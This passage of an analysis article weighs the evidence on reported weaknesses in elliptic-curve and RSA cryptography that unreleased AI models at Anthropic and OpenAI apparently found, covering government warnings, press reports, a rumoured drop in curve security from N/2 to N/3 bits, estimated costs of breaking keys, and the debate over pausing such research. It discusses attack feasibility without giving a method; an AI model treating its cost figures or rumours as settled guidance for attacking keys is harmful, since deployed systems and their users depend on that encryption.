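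The NCSC also kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. This is only weak evidence that British officials do not expect an attack that needs few resources soon. By Whitehouse's figures, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, so officials might have kept the timetable even if they did expect one.

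NIST (2026) said the same day that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that this statement appears to refer to the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures. NIST named no algorithm, but said it would soon bring forward the dates for retiring older standards.

In the most specific statement, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which rules out the ordinary software bugs that accounted for most of the full-strength breaks in Fluri and colleagues' benchmark. They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have restricted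 access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

### Reports from unnamed sources

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 3 December that the research had not cracked RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The newspaper had also reported that unreleased AI models found the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning. The companies confirmed this in a statement two days later, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). Their confirmation makes the RSA report more credible, though a method could weaken RSA somewhat without cracking a 2,048-bit key.

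The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request came weeks earlier and that nobody involved had publicly confirmed or denied it. The companies' statement on 5 December did not mention a pause.

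Axios published the strongest claim on 6 December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which drew on conversations in Washington and San Francisco. According to the text that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress in the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did.

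"Enough computing power" could mean that the companies have an attack that takes too much computation to run at present, or that they expect their models to find an attack if they spend more on the search. The second meaning fits the context better, and it would make the claim a forecast about AI research rather than a report of an existing attack. The claim also does not contradict the companies' statement, because a weakness can reduce the computation an attack needs without making it practical to break real keys.

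Anonymous claims on this subject had a poor record in November. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours, including false reports of an RSA break. *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (America 2.0, 2026) calls Aaronson the best-known person to spread the rumour and notes that he had not seen the work. Two days after his first post, Aaronson wrote that the breakthrough he knew specifics about posed no imminent danger to deployed systems. The December reports are better because they come from newspapers with several sources, but readers still can't tell how well those sources understood the mathematics.

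### Inferences from the NSA's list of algorithms

In technical advice published with its warning, the NSA told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Its examples include elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two curves that are longer than the common 256-bit ones. They also include EdDSA, a signature scheme that usually runs on a 256-bit curve, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about the same size. RSA is not among the examples.

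Valsorda infers from this that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a better quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a matching advance in quantum hardware. Contrary to all its earlier advice, the NSA now accepts hybrid key exchange, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. Valsorda takes this as a sign of haste, because the hybrid is the most widely available post-quantum option.

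Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident. The NSA's guidance from May 2025 already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same choices would have appeared in December with or without a new attack. Hurst suspects the warnings are urgent simply because AI is improving at mathematics and the government knows how slowly it replaces its own systems. In 2008, for example, officials gave federal agencies until December 2009 to adopt a security extension for internet domain names, and some federal domains still lack it. The urgency may also reflect a deadline under the NSA's existing rules, which falls on 1 January (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

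Hurst is right about the list, which can't be strong evidence of a new attack on 256-bit curves if the NSA would have published nearly the same list anyway. The change of policy on hybrids is better evidence, but it suggests haste and doesn't show which algorithm is weak. However, Hurst wrote before Whitehouse and the two companies made their statements, which make it harder to explain the warning by general caution alone.

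The companies' statement narrows the possibilities more than the list does, because moving to post-quantum standards replaces public-key methods but leaves ciphers such as AES in place. If that move is the remedy, the weaknesses are probably in factoring or in one of the discrete logarithm problems. If the Financial Times is also right about RSA, elliptic curves become the leading candidate. This is an inference that depends partly on two anonymous sources.

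Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, says the government or companies briefed his firm. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. He may be hinting that RSA is weaker too, or he may simply be giving the safest advice because he can't reveal which algorithm has the problem.

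### A rumour about 256-bit curves

A more precise claim was circulating by 5 December. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) reports speculation that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit elliptic curve from N/2 bits to N/3 but does not affect RSA. Cook does not vouch for the claim. The table shows what such a reduction would mean.

| Length of curve | Security at N/2 | Security at N/3 (rumour) |
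|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 128 bits | 85 bits |
| 384 bits | 192 bits | 128 bits |
| 521 bits | about 260 bits | about 174 bits |

A machine taking 10^18 steps a second would need about 11 trillion years for 2^128 steps but only about a year and a half for 2^(256/3). Cook estimates that breaking one 256-bit key would cost around $100 million in energy. Other rough calculations range from $10 million to $1 billion. An attack at that price would interest intelligence agencies and threaten very large cryptocurrency holdings, but it would not threaten ordinary bank customers. Such an attack would fit Whitehouse's comments about criminals, but so would many others.

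In L-notation, the attack would still be fully exponential (*a* = 1), with the constant c falling from 1/2 to 1/3. But it would run faster than square-root time on ordinary curves, as the carry-over view predicts. It would also matter at the key sizes people use, which nobody has shown for the published subexponential algorithms.

Several people seem to support the rumour, but they could all be drawing on the same leak, or partly on one another's guesses. Schneier first read the NSA's list as a sign of trouble with elliptic curves, then added that a "reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken. He did not know the details and stressed that he meant "broken" in the cryptographers' sense. Justin Drake, a Bitcoin security researcher, advised that people holding less than $10 million did not need to do anything. Cook thinks the figure may mean that Drake reached a similar estimate of the cost.

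Cook also mentions speculation that the NSA has known of the attack for a decade. In 2015 the agency stopped approving P-256 for classified information but accepted 3,072-bit RSA, although the usual estimates give both about 128 bits of security. If that speculation were true, P-384 would also give 128 bits, and the choice would make more sense. But the NSA also replaced AES-128 with AES-256 in the same revision, and nobody has broken AES-128. A wish for larger security margins, with RSA kept for older equipment, explains these changes at least as well.

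Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. Whitehouse's word "new" is slight evidence that it didn't, unless he meant new to Britain. Such discoveries have been kept secret before, as with differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. If the NSA did find the weakness first, the AI's discovery would be weaker evidence that AI can go beyond human cryptanalysts. It would also mean that the public record of failed attacks on elliptic curves had been misleading for years.

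### How far to trust the testimony

Two companies have publicly backed the claim, and both have previously announced mathematical results that outsiders could check. In October, for example, they posted refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within a day of each other. They also know that the government has seen at least some of the evidence, so they are very unlikely to have fabricated the claim outright.

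The companies did not say whether they had separately found the same weakness. If they did, each result supports the other, and a third laboratory could probably find the weakness too. If they found different ones, there is more than one weakness, but each claim is supported by only one laboratory.

Agreement among the official statements is weaker evidence than confirmation by several independent experts would be. Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and he did not say who had checked it. The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of mixed messages.

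The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to migrate their own systems in several years, but they have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and critical systems will finish earlier. That is expensive, and Soghoian warns that rushed migrations can take important systems offline, although the companies would have had to migrate eventually because of quantum computers. The new schedule shows that they take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how many bits of security any scheme has lost.

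Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms or said how much computation an attack would take. The public also doesn't know whether the researchers have recovered keys from smaller versions, how much human guidance the models had, or which other schemes the models failed to weaken. Without seeing the methods, outsiders can't tell whether the models succeeded by reasoning, as Claude did with HAWK, or by a search guided by an automatic score. "Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics" could mean a smaller exponent in the attack's running time or a large constant-factor speedup.

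The companies could prove more without revealing a method by publishing the solution to a challenge problem. If the rumour about elliptic curves were true, computing a logarithm on a 160-bit curve would take about 2^53 steps instead of 2^80. Such a solution would go beyond any published attack on a curve, and anyone could check it. Google took a comparable step with its zero-knowledge proof about its secret quantum circuits. However, a solved challenge would reveal which problem was weaker, which the companies have so far not disclosed.

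### The argument over slowing research

Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but opposes slowing the research because she thinks nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement when they argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in this argument because a pause would restrict their work, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

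The separate findings at two laboratories support her. If two teams reached such results within months, others with similar models probably can too, though a pause might delay them. Schneier, citing a report that OpenAI has told its researchers to stop this kind of work, expects the restriction to help "for a few months", until open-source models catch up. A few months would cover much of the time that Anthropic and OpenAI need to migrate their systems, but only a small part of the time Britain has allowed for migration.

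Goldwasser's argument also does not address theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress in breaking encryption. Doing less research would leave less to steal, but tighter security could also reduce that risk while allowing research to continue and help defenders learn which systems to replace first. Neither measure would protect traffic that an adversary has already recorded if its encryption turns out to be weak.
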